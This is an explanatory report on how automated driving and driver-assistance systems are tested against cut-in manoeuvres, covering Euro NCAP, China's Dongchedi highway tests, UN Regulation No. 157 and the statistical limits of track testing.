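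Euro NCAP's newer protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, again uses a standardised soft car as the target, and a large real vehicle blocks the view in the cut-out test. The programme's published grades cover much more than crash avoidance, so a buyer can't tell from a grade how a car would handle a cut-in. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, which covers nine cars from 2025, also considers how well a system informs and cooperates with the driver, and criticises Tesla for the name and marketing of Autopilot.

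In Britain, Leggett and Calcroft ran physical trials of their rating scheme for ALKS at two proving grounds, HORIBA MIRA and UTAC, alongside virtual tests. No car with ALKS was on sale there yet, so the trials were useful mainly for developing the test method.

### The Chinese highway tests

The most demanding public test with a cut-in took place in China in July 2025. The car website Dongchedi closed a real highway and put 36 cars with driver assistance through six dangerous situations. In the fifth, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), a vehicle joined from an entry ramp and cut aggressively across to the left lane, just ahead of the test car. A guardrail on the left kept the test car from steering around the vehicle.

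Only the best car of each brand took this test. Thompson (2025), in *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars*, writes that a small number passed. Electrek singles out the Tesla Model 3 as one of them. The Tesla Model X must also have passed, because it failed only in a construction zone.

Across all six situations, the cars passed 44 of 183 runs (24%) and failed the other 139, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Electrek's higher headline figure of 216 crashes equals 36 cars times six situations, and Electrek acknowledges that the number may not be literal.

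The pass rates are weak evidence of how often a given car would fail, because Dongchedi gave each car only one attempt at each situation (Luo, 2025, *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*). If a system avoids a particular crash half the time, two identical cars tested once each will get different results half the time. This may explain some odd differences within brands. For example, the Aito M9, with the brand's most sophisticated system, failed to avoid a truck in a night-time construction zone, while the cheaper M7 succeeded.

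Critics also complained that speeds and following distances differed between cars. This is a serious objection for a cut-in, because in the example a car driving at 110 km/h instead of 130 km/h needs only a quarter of the braking. Thompson adds that the tests took place at more than 120 km/h, while Chinese manufacturers promise working emergency braking only up to that speed.

Even so, the videos showed behaviour that a pass rate does not capture. Electrek reports that many systems first tried to swerve, even with no room beside them, and so lost time they needed for braking. In the cut-out test, a Xiaomi SU7 started to brake, eased off for a few moments, then braked again and crashed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a half-second pause uses up 5 m of the gap, more than the 3.2 m the ego vehicle had to spare in the example's moment-by-moment account.

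These results apply only to driver assistance. Luo quotes a senior Chinese police official, who said in July 2025 that all the "intelligent driving" systems in cars on sale in China counted as driver assistance. A person should have been watching the road in each situation, although Dongchedi's tests show how little time they might have had to step in.

### Evidence from the road

Official field data on cut-ins are scarce, partly because crash statistics have no category for them. Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to monitor crashes and other safety incidents that an active ALKS causes, and to report critical ones to the authorities. But another driver usually starts a cut-in crash, so a manufacturer that reads the rule narrowly could argue that its system did not cause the crash and leave it out of its monitoring. The regulation does, however, list collisions with other road users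 as an example of what to report.

The data recorder that the regulation requires may not help much either. Its stated purpose is to establish how the system and the human driver interacted, including who was in control, but an investigator would also need the gap and the closing speed.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare extreme cases. The figure supports testing ordinary cut-ins as well as hard ones, but it doesn't show that unusual situations are safe. If unusual situations made up 1% of the distance driven and 10% of crashes, their crash rate per kilometre would be 11 times that of ordinary driving.

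The best field evidence on ordinary cut-ins is Alhuraish and colleagues' study of Waymo's robotaxis, which found that the cars usually slowed only a little. Such recordings show that an automated system can handle ordinary cut-ins, mostly at city speeds, but they contain too few emergencies to estimate a crash rate.

### What track tests cannot show

A dummy on a platform follows its programmed path and completes the lane change, whereas real drivers may hesitate, stop halfway or return to their lane when they notice the car behind. The minimum list of cut-in tests in Regulation No. 157 includes no abandoned cut-in. The regulation does include a lane-keeping test with a vehicle close beside the automated car, and one in which the car must not brake hard for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. A system that brakes whenever a vehicle drifts in the next lane could therefore pass the required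 track tests, and the authority would have to notice the problem on public roads.

The required cut-in tests also have no vehicle behind the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues argue that an assessment has to consider whether hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at 130 km/h and copies its braking after a delay. By the time both have slowed to 90 km/h, the gap between them has shrunk by 11.1 m for every second of delay. If the driver started half a second (18 m) behind and reacts after 1.5 s, the gap shrinks to 1.4 m. If the driver reacts after 2 s, the cars collide, although the ego vehicle would have passed its cut-in test.

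Every car in a track test faces the gap the tester has chosen, so a careful system gets no credit for avoiding dangerous cut-ins. Liu and colleagues point out that a car can reduce the risk of a cut-in by staying out of other drivers' blind spots. A car that does this on the road will meet fewer dangerous cut-ins than one that doesn't, even if both react equally well once a cut-in begins.

Rare sensor failures are the hardest to find. In a separate check of how the system responds to faults, Regulation No. 157 requires the authority to simulate a fault in at least one component, but not several faults at once. The public road test uses a fault-free system. A working sensor can also miss a vehicle, for example because of glare or the vehicle's unusual shape. If this happened in one of every 1,000 cut-ins, 20 track runs would have a 2% chance of revealing it, and a tester would need about 3,000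 runs for a 95% chance. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 km a day on highways as busy as those in the German recordings, would meet that many cut-ins in a day.
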